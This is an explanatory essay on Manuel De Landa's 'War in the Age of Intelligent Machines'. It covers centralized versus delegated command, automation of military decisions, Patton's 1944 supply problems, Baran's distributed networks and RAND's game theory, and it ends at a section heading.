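# Manuel De Landa on logistics, RAND, game theory and automated war games in War in the Age of Intelligent Machines

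## The book and the argument of "Bloodless Transfusion"

Manuel De Landa's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) is a history of warfare and computing. De Landa (also spelled DeLanda) argues that armies have tried for centuries to take human judgment out of war, first by training soldiers to act without thinking and later by moving decisions into machines. In his view, computers let armed forces extend that effort from handling weapons to tactics, supply and strategy. Zone Books published the book in the year of the Persian Gulf War, when television viewers had just watched footage from a guided bomb as it fell on its target.

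De Landa, born in 1952, made short experimental films in the 1970s and early 1980s and wrote graphics software, according to Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography*. He had no training as a military historian. He later taught at Columbia University and the Pratt Institute. His book opens with a thought experiment in which a future robot historian looks back on the origins of its own kind and sees people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers". Erik Davis quoted that line in his 1992 review for the Voice Literary Supplement, also titled *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*. The device lets De Landa focus on the skills that people pass on to machines rather than on great generals and inventors.

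De Landa bases the robot on a theory of self-organization, which he took from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and from the science of chaos. Order can arise without a plan when a system crosses a critical point, as when molecules in a solution start to oscillate in step. De Landa treats armies as such systems, though he grants that the step from chemistry to society still rests on analogy. A reader can accept either this theory or his argument about who should make decisions in war without accepting the other.

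De Landa sorts war into four levels, with weapons the lowest. Tactics is the use of weapons and troops in a battle, strategy connects battles to one another and to politics, and logistics gathers and moves the people, food, fuel and ammunition that the other levels use. He works through the four levels in his first chapter, "Collision Course", where he discusses war games, supply and the RAND Corporation, the California research institute that brought mathematics to nuclear strategy. The second chapter, "Bloodless Transfusion", describes how control passed from people into hardware and software. The third, "Policing the Spectrum", covers surveillance.

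### Friction and the two ways of commanding

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, used the word friction for whatever upsets a plan in war, such as weather, fear, error, bad luck or enemy action. Commanders cannot abolish friction, but they can choose who deals with it. Under central command, headquarters makes the decisions and the units carry them out, while under delegated command, headquarters sets an aim and the officers on the spot decide how to reach it. De Landa took this contrast from the military historian Martin van Creveld, as Bousquet notes in the 2007 doctoral thesis *The Scientific Way of Warfare*. Van Creveld concluded from the historical record that armies coped better with uncertainty when they leaned toward delegation.

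Central control makes matters worse. A headquarters that wants to decide everything has to know everything, so it asks for more reports. The reports take time to send and read, and some contradict each other. Orders have to spell out every detail because the people who receive them are not allowed to fill the gaps, and the situation has often changed by the time an order arrives. The commander feels more certain, but the army as a whole is less certain than before. A lieutenant who is allowed to act on what she can see needs very few of these reports and orders. Friction remains, but it is spread across many people who each absorb a small share.

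De Landa compares the armies of different periods to machines, a scheme that Bousquet traces to the philosopher Michel Serres. The army of Frederick the Great was a clockwork. Its soldiers had little reason to be loyal, its officers did not trust them out of sight, and drill fixed their movements in advance. HistoryNet likewise describes Frederick's discipline as draining his army's initiative. Napoleon's army was a motor. It relied on the loyalty of citizens and could therefore send detached forces to find the enemy. The German Blitzkrieg of the Second World War was a network, in which radio linked tanks, aircraft and infantry, and junior commanders could improvise.

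The Germans could just as well have used radio to control every tank from headquarters. Van Creveld insisted, and Bousquet agrees, that no technology determines whether command is centralized or delegated. If they are right, computers do not determine it either, and De Landa's worry has to be about how armed forces choose to use them.

### From drill to program

"Bloodless Transfusion" starts with discipline. De Landa, in *Economics, Computers and the War Machine*, an essay of 1998 that goes over much of the same ground, gives the example of Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch armies in their revolt against Spain. Maurice broke the loading, aiming and firing of a gun into tiny movements, redesigned them for speed and had his men repeat them until they no longer needed to think. As a body the soldiers became far more effective. Each of them, De Landa writes, lost control of his own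 actions on the battlefield. (De Landa dates the method to the 1560s, which cannot be right, as Maurice was born in 1567. His reforms belong to the 1590s.)

Drill replaces a soldier's judgment with an officer's. For a machine to take over some of the officer's work too, judgment has to be written down. In his 1994 essay *Embedded Intelligence and Processes of Self-Organization*, De Landa describes the history of computing as a "slow migration" of problem-solving skills from the human body into formal systems and then into devices. Aristotle's syllogisms turned a little reasoning into a recipe. The logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege added more recipes in the nineteenth century, and in the 1930s the engineer Claude Shannon showed that electrical switches could carry out Boole's operations of "and", "or" and "not".

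The British mathematician Alan Turing supplied the general case. In 1936 he described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. It follows a finite table that gives, for each state and each symbol read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Such a table is a string of symbols, so it can also go on a tape, and Turing proved that a single universal machine can read the table of any other such machine and do exactly what that machine would do.

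De Landa is interested in two consequences. First, a machine can become a text. A word processor, for example, is a typewriter in the form of a program. Second, programs can operate on other programs and on themselves, which gives a computer limited control over its own operation.

Turing imagined a machine with an endless tape, but real computers needed small, reliable parts, which De Landa says the Pentagon helped pay for. Transistors were at first too expensive for the civilian market to support alone, and by 1953, in his account, the US Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of their development. The armed forces lost their hold on the technology when civilian sales took off, and De Landa reads the Pentagon's 1980s program for very fast integrated circuits as an attempt to regain it. In the 1998 essay, he concedes that the computer would have arrived without the Second World War,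 only later. His criticism is that military money shaped what people used computers for in peacetime.

Up to this point, the histories of discipline and computing have little connection. Boole's notation for "and", for example, took no authority away from anyone. The two histories become connected in the factory. In the early nineteenth century Joseph-Marie Jacquard stored weaving patterns on punched cards that controlled the loom, so the weaver no longer had to remember the pattern. Mass production later reduced the reliance on workers' skill in a similar way for long runs of identical goods. But as late as the Second World War, manufacturers still depended on skilled machinists to make small batches of complicated metal parts.

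The US Air Force set out to change that in the 1950s with numerical control. An engineer draws the part, a programmer turns the drawing into data on cards or tape, and the data control the machines that drill, mill and bore the metal. To make a different part, the factory changes the program and keeps the machines. The Air Force paid for the research, the software, the training of operators and programmers, and even the equipment that its contractors bought. The historian David Noble, whom De Landa quotes at length, wrote that management now "has the capacity to bypass the worker". The programmer now made decisions that a machinist used to make at the bench, such as how fast to cut and in what order.

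A Marxist would object that this is simply capitalism, in which owners have always wanted to take control of the work away from the workers, and that the Air Force just happened to pay for it. De Landa replies with the economic historian Fernand Braudel, who found large banks and trading companies side by side with feudal institutions and small producers as early as the fourteenth century. De Landa concludes that there was never a single "capitalist system" that could have determined the military's role, and that armies influenced industry in their own right. Braudel's evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the aircraft companies may well have had their own reasons to want fewer machinists. The subsidy is better evidence of military influence, since firms eager for the new machines would hardly have needed the Air Force to buy them.

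A numerically controlled lathe still follows a list of instructions from top to bottom. With conditional branching, a program tests a result and goes to one instruction if the test succeeds and to another if it fails, so the order depends on results obtained during the run. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed this into his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. De Landa likens the addition of branching to a promotion from worker to manager. Later programmers wrote small routines that lie idle until a certain pattern appears in the data. With sensors attached, outside events can trigger responses that nobody scheduled, and De Landa thinks that a true robot needs software of this kind.

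The last ingredient is expertise. An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Its knowledge base holds the rules, its inference engine applies them to the case at hand, and its interface lets a person ask questions and read the answers. For example, a rule might classify a fast, approaching aircraft as hostile if it sends no friendly radio signal. A doctor or an air-defense officer knows thousands of such things, many of them only as rules of thumb, and the builders of expert systems set out to write them down.

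In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, combined these pieces in its Strategic Computing program. Japan had recently announced its Fifth Generation project to build reasoning machines, and DARPA did not want to fall behind. It chose three showpieces: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Only the vehicle had to operate without a person at the controls, while the other two systems gave advice to people.

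### When the program stops advising

De Landa did not expect advisory programs to remain advisers. Better sensors and radios send a headquarters more data than its staff can read, and commanders turn into managers of information. The obvious remedy is a program that sorts the data and recommends a response. De Landa feared that the armed forces would pool such expertise in "knowledge banks" and be tempted to replace the specialists the programs were supposed to help. He warned that the programs might eventually stop being "mere mechanical advisers" and acquire "executive capabilities". Gareth Branwyn reprinted that passage in Street Tech's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, another review with the book's title. The argument centers on the point at which people are out of the loop, meaning that a machine makes the decision without them.

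In strategy, crossing it would mean replacing national leaders with programs, as RAND had already done in its war games with two programs called Sam and Ivan. In weapons, it would mean building what De Landa calls a predatory machine, one that selects and attacks human targets by itself. A laser-guided bomb is not a predatory machine, because a person has picked the target, and neither is a cruise missile that compares the ground below it with a stored map.

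De Landa pointed to two prototypes. BRAVE 3000 was a drone that flew into enemy airspace to provoke a radar into switching on, then homed in on the signal, "in a sense 'deciding' to destroy a particular radar station on its own". PROWLER was a small unmanned tank with guns and cameras, intended for long-range patrols and attacks.

De Landa put "deciding" in quotation marks, and the word does call for caution. People had chosen radar stations as the target before BRAVE took off, and the drone only found one. Whether it made an executive decision or just carried out theirs depends on how much one thinks was left to choose. PROWLER would be the clearer case, because it would have to tell people apart from their surroundings and treat some of them as targets. De Landa admitted that such machines needed breakthroughs in artificial intelligence and might be far off.

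De Landa also thought that event-driven software and expert rules from the same research, which can run a robot, could be used in an interface that shows a person what the machine is doing and leaves the decision to her. He called this the "people-computer partnership" and saw its beginnings in the personal computer, which the armed forces had been slow to adopt. He saw another opening in a contradiction within the military, whose own research had produced ARPANET, a computer network without a central controller. He advised against sabotage because viruses and attacks on machines would waste time that people outside the military could still use to build something better. Dreamflesh's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a reader's review, notes that De Landa states all this openly only in his final pages and credits him with keeping his portrait of the military clear until then.

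### Robots in place of soldiers

Reviewers in the early 1990s disagreed about the book, but mostly not about its prose. Davis called the book remarkable but found the writing "about as elegant as an instruction manual". According to a record at Elon University, the first issue of Wired welcomed it as a source of hope for people who wanted decentralized and humane relations with machines. Bousquet later complained that De Landa wrote before military theorists had taken much interest in chaos and complexity, and could only guess that the armed forces would resist such ideas for a long time.

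The most serious objection came from Will Warner (1993), in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a review for Technology Review. Warner argued that war is cruel and that people have always looked for weapons that let them fight at less risk to themselves. If robots can replace soldiers in the slaughter, he wrote, they "will and should be deployed". He accepted that a country which loses no soldiers may go to war more recklessly, but he thought De Landa counted that danger and forgot the larger one of sending human soldiers into fire. Warner said De Landa wrote as though the alternative to high-tech war were peace, when experience suggests that it is war with cruder weapons. He also doubted the technology, because computers could reason well enough about a situation once somebody had described it but could not see. He expected managers to settle for whatever the engineers found possible,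 perhaps a machine that guards a perimeter or finds a path through a minefield.

De Landa's answer has to be pieced together, and the best part of it starts from a distinction that Warner also draws. A tank with a remote driver protects the crew as well as a tank with no driver, so the wish to protect soldiers is a reason to take them out of the vehicle but not, by itself, a reason to take them out of the decision. Warner could reply that an enemy can jam a radio link, or that a remote operator may be too slow, and in some battles both will be true. But Warner would then be arguing from military advantage rather than mercy.

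The rest of De Landa's case is about command. In *1000 Years of War*, an interview with the journal CTheory from around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he said that he had criticized the drive to get "humans out of the loop" throughout the book, and again in his one live lecture to the military. (Tyler lists a 1998 talk at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas.) He wanted soldiers in the field with up-to-date information to have more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. An army whose planners monopolize knowledge is brittle, he said, and the danger begins when people who do not go to war make the decisions. He added that those who do "the actual killing and dying" are never so careless.

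"Never" is too strong, because soldiers in the field have massacred civilians without any order from a planner. Those massacres don't refute the weaker claim that people who share the risk have more reason to be careful. That claim is the one relevant to Warner, since robots remove those people.

The interviewers asked whether a recent strike in Yemen, in which a drone had killed six suspected members of al-Qaida, was a decisive step toward autonomous killing machines. De Landa did not think the strike had crossed the threshold he had warned of, because someone was guiding the drone from a distance. But he said the way "intelligence" reached weapons had changed. Instead of using very expensive smart bombs, the armed forces were fitting cheap satellite-navigation equipment to the ordinary bombs they already had.

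Such a plain answer is harder to give now, partly because it often remains unclear which technologies the term "autonomous weapons" covers and what they can do, as Bareis and Bächle observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2025) judged that all the technology for a machine that hunts people on its own seems to exist. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft international rules but left open whether those rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty". The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command at work by October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 in "Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command".

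## Military logistics: central planning against local initiative

De Landa disputes the view that supply is the part of war best suited to central planning. That view is plausible because tons, miles and gallons are easy to count, and fear and bad luck seem to matter less in a depot than on a battlefield. De Landa treats supply as the running of a network. The philosopher John Protevi's outline of the book, *Manuel DeLanda*, lists the basic problems De Landa saw in it: estimating demand, controlling traffic, clearing bottlenecks and making decisions on poor information.

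These problems make each other worse. Suppose a depot sends a division too little ammunition. The division sends urgent requests, and extra trucks crowd the road. Deliveries become harder to predict, so other divisions order extra to be safe. The depot's staff then know less about the real demand than they did at the start. Friction builds up in a supply network much as it does in a chain of command, and De Landa proposes the same remedy, which is to let the people on the spot deal with as much of it as they can.

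### From plunder to the supply base

For much of history, armies avoided the problem by taking what they needed from wherever they were. After the fall of the western Roman Empire, armies in western Europe resorted to plunder, according to History of War's *Military Logistics*. Charlemagne was an exception, because his wagon trains and fortified supply posts let him campaign up to 1,000 miles away.

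An army that lives by plunder soon strips the land around it. De Landa describes a threshold beyond which such an army has to keep moving or starve. A siege is therefore harder to supply than a march. Van Creveld writes in *War of the accountants*, a chapter of his 1977 book *Supplying War*, that the Duke of Marlborough's march to the Danube caused far fewer administrative difficulties than the smallest siege run by the Marquis de Louvois.

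Michel Le Tellier and his son Louvois, war ministers of Louis XIV of France, stocked magazines, or storehouses, with food and fodder before a campaign so that an army could stay in one place longer. De Landa sees this as the beginnings of supply from a base, but he considers the system still basically predatory.

Armies could live this way because they mostly needed food and fodder. In van Creveld's model, as Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* summarizes it, armies could easily carry all their ammunition and spare weapons until the late nineteenth century. Faster-firing guns and gasoline engines then made them depend on steady resupply. Soldiers could take bread and hay from a village, but they would rarely find shells there, or enough gasoline for a tank division, so supply lines had to start at factories and oil wells.

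### Military control in the factory

De Landa thinks that armies shaped factories as well as buying from them. His 1998 essay starts with the French armories of the late eighteenth century, which tried to make weapons from interchangeable parts. American arsenals took the idea further in the early nineteenth century. If any lock is to fit any musket, workers can no longer file each piece until it fits its neighbor. They must all work to the same measurements, and someone must check the results. The military engineers found that standard parts required standard routines, which they enforced with discipline and constant monitoring.

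Military methods then spread to company management. Military engineers helped create the first American railroads, and De Landa quotes the historian Charles O'Connell on how closely the railroad companies came to resemble the Army, with staff bureaus, written regulations and standard reports to headquarters. Other large companies then copied the railroads. After the Second World War, business schools taught a "management science" that had grown out of military operations research. Cowen's *Citizenship of Stuff* cites De Landa for the claim that companies also inherited logistics from the armed forces, and *The Deadly Life of Logistics* describes how they turned it into a science of "business logistics" covering both production and distribution.

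De Landa objects to the transfer of military production methods, because he thinks the military structure of command comes with them. He does not object to military products. He accepts, for example, that civilians may have benefited from Napoleon's support for the canned food industry.

The railroad evidence is weaker than it looks. A company that runs trains in both directions over hundreds of miles needs timetables, written rules and regular reports whether or not its founders served in the military. The engineers' careers show that the Army could have supplied the model, but not that the railroads would have looked very different without it. De Landa himself says the influence ran both ways. The arsenals are a better case because the armed forces owned them, managed them and bought what they made.

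Standardization also gave soldiers more freedom at the front, which complicates De Landa's story, because the same routines took decisions away from factory workers. One of the interviewers in *1000 Years of War* pointed out that American soldiers in the Second World War could repair their own vehicles with pieces from wrecked ones because so many parts were interchangeable. De Landa replied that planners should not choose equipment without thinking about who will repair it. That is true, but it is an argument about which standards to choose, and somebody still has to choose them for the whole army.

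### Patton against the forecasts

General George Patton's advance across France in August 1944 is De Landa's main example of local initiative defeating the planners' calculations. Van Creveld had already given reason to distrust such calculations when he found no clear connection between the amount of preparation and success in the campaigns his book covers. Napoleon launched two of his most successful campaigns, in 1805 and 1809, with almost no preparation. He then prepared for the invasion of Russia more thoroughly than anyone before him, and lost his army.

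This comparison doesn't show that preparation is useless, because commanders prepare most for the campaigns they expect to be hardest, and one would expect some of those to fail. Van Creveld also opens *Supplying War* by warning that generals cannot move armies wherever and as fast as they like, and that commanders who forgot this have probably ruined more campaigns than the enemy has.

*The Tyranny of Logistics*, part of the US Army's official history, gives the planned and actual figures for 1944. The table counts days from the Normandy landings on June 6.

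| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Allied forces reach the Seine | Day 90, then a pause of at least a month | Day 79, with no pause |
| US divisions supplied on day 90 | At most 12, at the Seine | 16, at 150 miles beyond the Seine |
| US forces reach the German border near Aachen | Day 330 | About day 100 |

The advance was even faster than the table suggests, because it started late. On day 49 American forces had only reached the line planned for day 20. In the next 30 days they covered a distance the planners had allowed 70 days for.

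The planners wrongly expected the Germans to make a stand at each major river, and they prepared for a fairly steady advance. Once the German army in Normandy collapsed, the commanders chasing it could see that the forecast no longer applied. If they had kept to the schedule, they would have spent September on the Seine while the Germans recovered. So far, the campaign supports De Landa's lesson.

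Isegoria's *He foresaw that his army would be in continuous motion* (2026) quotes the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall's account of Patton meeting three supply generals the day before his army attacked into Brittany. Patton told them he had three days of fuel, ammunition and food. "That's all we need for the start," he said, and he left it to them to bring up the rest. The Pennsylvania National Guard's *XX Corps Crossing the Moselle* reports that on August 31 one of Patton's corps sent seventeen tanks to Verdun, but only three arrived because the rest ran out of fuel. The corps had advanced 400 miles in under four weeks and lost contact with the main German rear guard, and it then waited five days for fuel.

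HistoryNet puts the combined gasoline consumption of Patton's Third Army and the neighboring First Army at about 800,000 gallons a day. A post on RallyPoint, a forum for soldiers and veterans, puts the Third Army's own needs at 400,000. At roughly six pounds a gallon, the two armies needed about 2,400 tons a day. The Red Ball Express, a truck service that the Army improvised in late August, carried far more than that at its peak. World War 2 in Review's *Red Ball Express* reports that nearly 6,000 vehicles delivered 12,342 tons of supplies on August 29. But in those first days the trucks ran from the beaches to the area around Chartres, southwest of Paris and far west of Verdun.

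Distance was the main difficulty, and it grew as Patton advanced. When the front is twice as far away, a truck's round trip takes two days instead of one, so it delivers half as much per day. It also burns more fuel on each trip. By September the American supply lines were 450 miles long, and neither the railroads nor the pipelines had kept up.

The supply service achieved far more than the planners had thought possible, and a defender of De Landa could count this as another failure of central forecasting. *The Tyranny of Logistics* argues that the service managed it only with makeshifts that could not last. It took trucks from newly arrived divisions, which then could not move, and neglected to replace worn equipment. Some soldiers hijacked supplies, and whole truck companies disappeared to other users. As an official history, it may be kinder to supply officers than Patton would have been,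 but its account of the tanks and trucks is hard to dismiss. After six weeks of driving without proper maintenance, many were badly worn and there were almost no spare parts near the front, so gasoline alone would not have kept the army going for long.

The ports fit De Landa's argument even less well, because the central planners had wanted several ways into the supply network and the advance left it dependent on very few. The planners had counted on unloading nearly 14,000 tons a day in Brittany by day 90. In early August the Allied command sent most of Patton's Third Army east instead, and only pressure from the supply planners kept a full corps in Brittany. On day 90 the Allies held only St. Malo among the Brittany ports, and all American supplies still came in through Cherbourg and the beaches. One of the planners saw some poetic justice in the Third Army's later shortages. The decision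 to go east may still have been right, since it helped to destroy a German army and to open the way to Antwerp, a much better port.

Local initiative also gave no way to decide who should get the fuel. At the end of August, supporters of a quick thrust by the Third Army wanted to send ten or twelve divisions across the Rhine, perhaps as far as Frankfurt. Supplying them would have meant halting other armies and delaying the capture of Antwerp. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's army group in the north also wanted priority, for a drive to Berlin. Each headquarters knew its own opportunity best, but neither could judge what its fuel was worth to the other. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, rejected the Third Army's thrust. He had hoped to advance strongly in both directions, but he wrote to Washington on August 24, in a letter quoted in *The Halt at the Meuse*, that he had concluded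 the northeast had to come first.

De Landa would probably accept that someone in Eisenhower's position had to choose, even if he thought Eisenhower chose badly. He looked for a compromise between autonomy and integration, with a single strategic plan and local freedom in carrying it out. The campaign supports that compromise much better than it supports a general preference for local initiative.

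### Networks without a center

De Landa found a model for local decisions in computer networks. The enemy will try to cut a supply network, so it has to keep working after it loses some of its parts. If every route passes through one headquarters or one junction, a single hit can stop everything. His example of a better design was ARPANET, which began operating in 1969. In his description, messages have enough "local intelligence" to find their own way. (Strictly speaking, a message carries little more than an address. The computers at the junctions decide where to send it next.)

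The engineer Paul Baran had worked out the military case for such a network at RAND in the early 1960s. He wanted American commanders to be able to communicate after a Soviet nuclear attack. The telephone system might not survive one, because so many calls passed through a few switching centers. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) proposed a mesh in which each station connects to several neighbors. He measured redundancy as the ratio of links to stations. A large square grid has a redundancy of about two, since every station has four links and shares each of them with a neighbor.

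Baran then simulated attacks that destroyed stations at random. He counted a station as a survivor only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of intact stations. With a redundancy of about three, even a heavy attack cut off very few stations beyond those it destroyed, and further links added little. Since the mesh could tolerate failures, Baran could also build it from cheap, unreliable parts.

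The junctions in this network can route messages without a central office tracking the network's state. Each message carries a count of the links it has crossed. If a message from station X arrives at a junction over the western link after crossing four links, the junction records that X is about four links away in that direction. It sends traffic for X west as long as that link works, and otherwise uses the next best link. After an attack, the junctions update their routes using the messages that still get through.

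The Air Force never built Baran's network, and ARPANET had a different purpose. Robert Taylor, who started the project at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, wanted researchers at different institutions to share expensive computers. His own office had three terminals for three computers that could not communicate with one another. The project's engineers did learn from Baran's reports. Stephen Lukasik, who directed the agency in the early 1970s, later wrote that the control of nuclear forces was one of the reasons for funding the network, so the civilian version of the story is also slightly oversimplified. Nemenyi (2019) attributes the invention to the circle around the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had promoted the idea of connected computers at the agency.

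De Landa can accept most of this, because a network may be robust regardless of why it was built. But it weakens his hope that the armed forces had come to need decentralization themselves. The Pentagon paid for ARPANET as a decentralized network for researchers, but that doesn't show it was willing to give up control over its own supplies. A decentralized network can also fail as a whole. In October 1980 a few corrupted status messages spread from junction to junction and made all of ARPANET unusable for several hours, because every junction followed the same faulty rules.

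De Landa wanted to go further than routing. He imagined many "demons", routines that lie idle until a pattern in the data activates them, forming "computational societies" that resemble ecosystems or markets, in which programs trade resources such as computing time. This might solve Eisenhower's problem, since the price of fuel in a market would show each army how badly others wanted it. De Landa recognized that such a system would need property, a currency and protection against theft and forgery, and the hijacking of supplies in 1944 shows why. Even if the traders were honest, headquarters would still have to decide how much money each army could spend, so much of the original decision would remain.

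A computer can also resend a lost message because it keeps a copy, whereas an army can't recover gasoline that burns in a tanker. Baran's extra links were cheap, but an extra route for an army means another port, another road and more trucks. Baran's results support having several ports, as the planners wanted in 1944, but they give no reason to think that clever routing could have made up for the missing ones.

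Traffic is closer to De Landa's model, since drivers can change their route when they learn of a jam. In his 1994 essay on intelligent highways, which Tyler summarizes, he preferred vehicles that communicate with one another to control from a center. But he did not think decentralization was always better. In the CTheory interview he compared centralization to phosphorus, which feeds the soil in small amounts but poisons it in large ones. The threshold depends on the soil, so nobody can know it in advance. For a society, he said, the right amount is "to be decided by social experiments". An army has trouble running such experiments in a real war because it cannot repeat a campaign under a different plan, such as August 1944 with Patton waiting at the Seine, and compare the results.

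## Operations research, game theory and nuclear strategy at RAND

A mathematician can try to calculate how a campaign would have gone under another plan. De Landa accepts that such calculations worked in simple cases of tactics and supply. But according to Protevi's outline *Manuel DeLanda*, he thinks they led to disaster in strategy, because strategy includes diplomacy as well as fighting and has to leave both sides a way to stop.

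### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much an advantage in numbers is worth in battle. He assumed that every soldier can fire at the enemy and hits at a steady rate, so an army loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting. Let A and B be the soldiers left on the two sides, and let k be the rate at which one soldier hits. With equal weapons, k is the same for both sides:

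dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

If we multiply the equation for A by A and the equation for B by B, both right-hand sides become −kAB. So A² and B² shrink at the same rate, and A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800. The difference of the squares is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000, so when the last of the 800 falls, the larger army still has √360,000 = 600 soldiers. If the 800 instead arrive as two successive groups of 400, the larger army has about 917 soldiers left after the first fight and about 825 after the second. The smaller army then inflicts about 175 losses instead of 400.

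A 1975 RAND report dismissed Lanchester's law as little more than a mathematical form of a principle commanders knew long before him, that they should concentrate their forces. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* lists nine later tests against records of land battles, none of which confirmed the square law. The institute assembled the data for all nine and promotes a competing method, but outside researchers ran eight of the tests independently. Lanchester himself had warned that special conditions on land could suspend or mask the effect. For example, soldiers take cover, and many of them cannot see the enemy.

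### From depth charges to future wars

Operations research started with narrower questions and better data. In the spring of 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett joined the British Coastal Command, whose aircraft were attacking German U-boats but damaging very few. The crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet because they assumed that a U-boat would see the aircraft two minutes before the attack and would have time to dive that deep.

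According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Blackett and his colleagues found from the combat records that the assumption was correct on average but misleading. Once a boat had dived 100 feet, the pilot no longer knew where it was and would almost certainly miss. The boats he could still hit had noticed the aircraft late and had only reached about 25 feet. Coastal Command reset the charges to 25 feet, and the results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

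Blackett had records of many similar attacks, a clear measure of success and a recommendation that the pilots could try at once. Bousquet adds that air and sea are simpler and more uniform than land, which makes them easier to model. Few of these conditions held for Patton's advance, and none would hold in a nuclear war.

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, worried that the scientists would go back to their universities after the war. In the fall of 1945 he had $30 million left in his research budget and promised $10 million of it to the Douglas Aircraft Company for a group to study intercontinental warfare. This was Project RAND, short for "research and development". It became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948 and kept working for the Air Force under contract.

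Blackett had taken the aircraft and depth charges as given and looked for a better way to use them. RAND's researchers used systems analysis to try to work out which weapons the Air Force should buy for a war that might come years later. Ed Paxson, who pioneered this approach, wanted one equation for an entire bombing campaign. Bousquet recounts that it was to include the cost and weight of each bomber, its route and refueling, the expected losses, the accuracy of the bombs and the weather. A bomber with ten features has 1,024 possible versions if each feature has two options, and more than a million if each has four. The analysts needed computers to compare them, as well as numbers for many things that nobody had measured.

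In 1961 Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and brought former RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Charles Hitch, who had headed RAND's economics division, introduced a budgeting system that compared programs across the services. He described systems analysis as economics for the public sector. A company can compare costs and benefits in dollars. The Pentagon has no common unit for tanks and national security, so it can only try to get the most from a fixed budget or reach a fixed goal as cheaply as possible.

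Alain Enthoven, another RAND analyst, once told a general, "I have fought as many nuclear wars as you have." This was a fair answer to an officer who claimed to know better from experience, since neither man had fought any. But the same lack of experience meant that Enthoven had nothing like Blackett's combat records.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax rule

Game theory deals with an enemy who makes choices, whereas in Lanchester's equations the enemy shoots at a fixed rate and never changes his plan. The mathematician John von Neumann published game theory's central theorem in 1928, wrote the standard book on the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and became a consultant to RAND in December 1947.

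Suppose ten bombers can fly by a northern or a southern route, and the defender can guard only one route well. The table shows how many bombers get through. The game is zero-sum because every bomber that gets through is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender.

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers fly north | 2 | 8 |
| Bombers fly south | 6 | 4 |

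An attacker who always flies south gets at least four bombers through, and a defender who always guards the north lets no more than six through. To improve on these results, each side tries to guess what the other will do.

Von Neumann's solution was to choose at random with the right odds. If the attacker flies north a quarter of the time, an average of five bombers get through whichever route the defender guards. If the defender guards each route half the time, the average is also five whatever the attacker does. Neither side can improve on this, even if it knows the other's odds. Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has such a value. The minimax rule is to choose the strategy that minimizes your largest expected loss.

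This pessimism is reasonable in a zero-sum game, because the other player gains from your losses, but it is a poor guide to a nuclear war that both sides could lose.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a very different kind of game at RAND in 1950, as Amadae recounts in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker soon added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. In the version below, each cell gives your points first and the other player's second.

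| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get five points for defecting and three for cooperating. If the other player defects, you get one point for defecting and nothing for cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two rational players get one point each when they could have had three.

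American Heritage applies the prisoner's dilemma to the arms race, with "build more" as defection. It attributes the result to distrust, because neither side could be confident that the other would keep a treaty. But trust would not solve the problem in a single round of the game, because a player gains by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate.

Repetition can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate, and each threatens to defect forever after the other's first defection. A player who defects scores five instead of three in that round, but one instead of three in every later round, so the player gains two points once and then loses two points each round. Defecting therefore raises the player's expected total only if the expected number of later rounds is less than one. If w is the chance of another round each time, that number is w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1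 − w), which is at least one when w is at least one half.

The threat works only while the players think they may meet again. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real people do not always reason this way. Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics division, play a version of the game 100 times. Both men cooperated in 60 of the rounds.

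Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to send in computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 62 the second. Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects first. It won because it and its partners often earned three points a round, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

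Axelrod also ran a version in which successful programs became more common from one round to the next. *The evolution of cooperation* describes how exploiters drove out the programs that never retaliated. The exploiters then did worse than the programs that cooperated but retaliated. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod concludes that reciprocity can sustain cooperation even among egoists if they are likely enough to keep meeting. Later work has complicated this conclusion. Singer (2015), in *Game Theory Calls Cooperation Into Question*, reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist William Press found a new solution to the game, which has created new puzzles for biologists. Some of their strategies let a player force an opponent who adapts to accept the smaller share of the gains.

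### What De Landa holds against RAND

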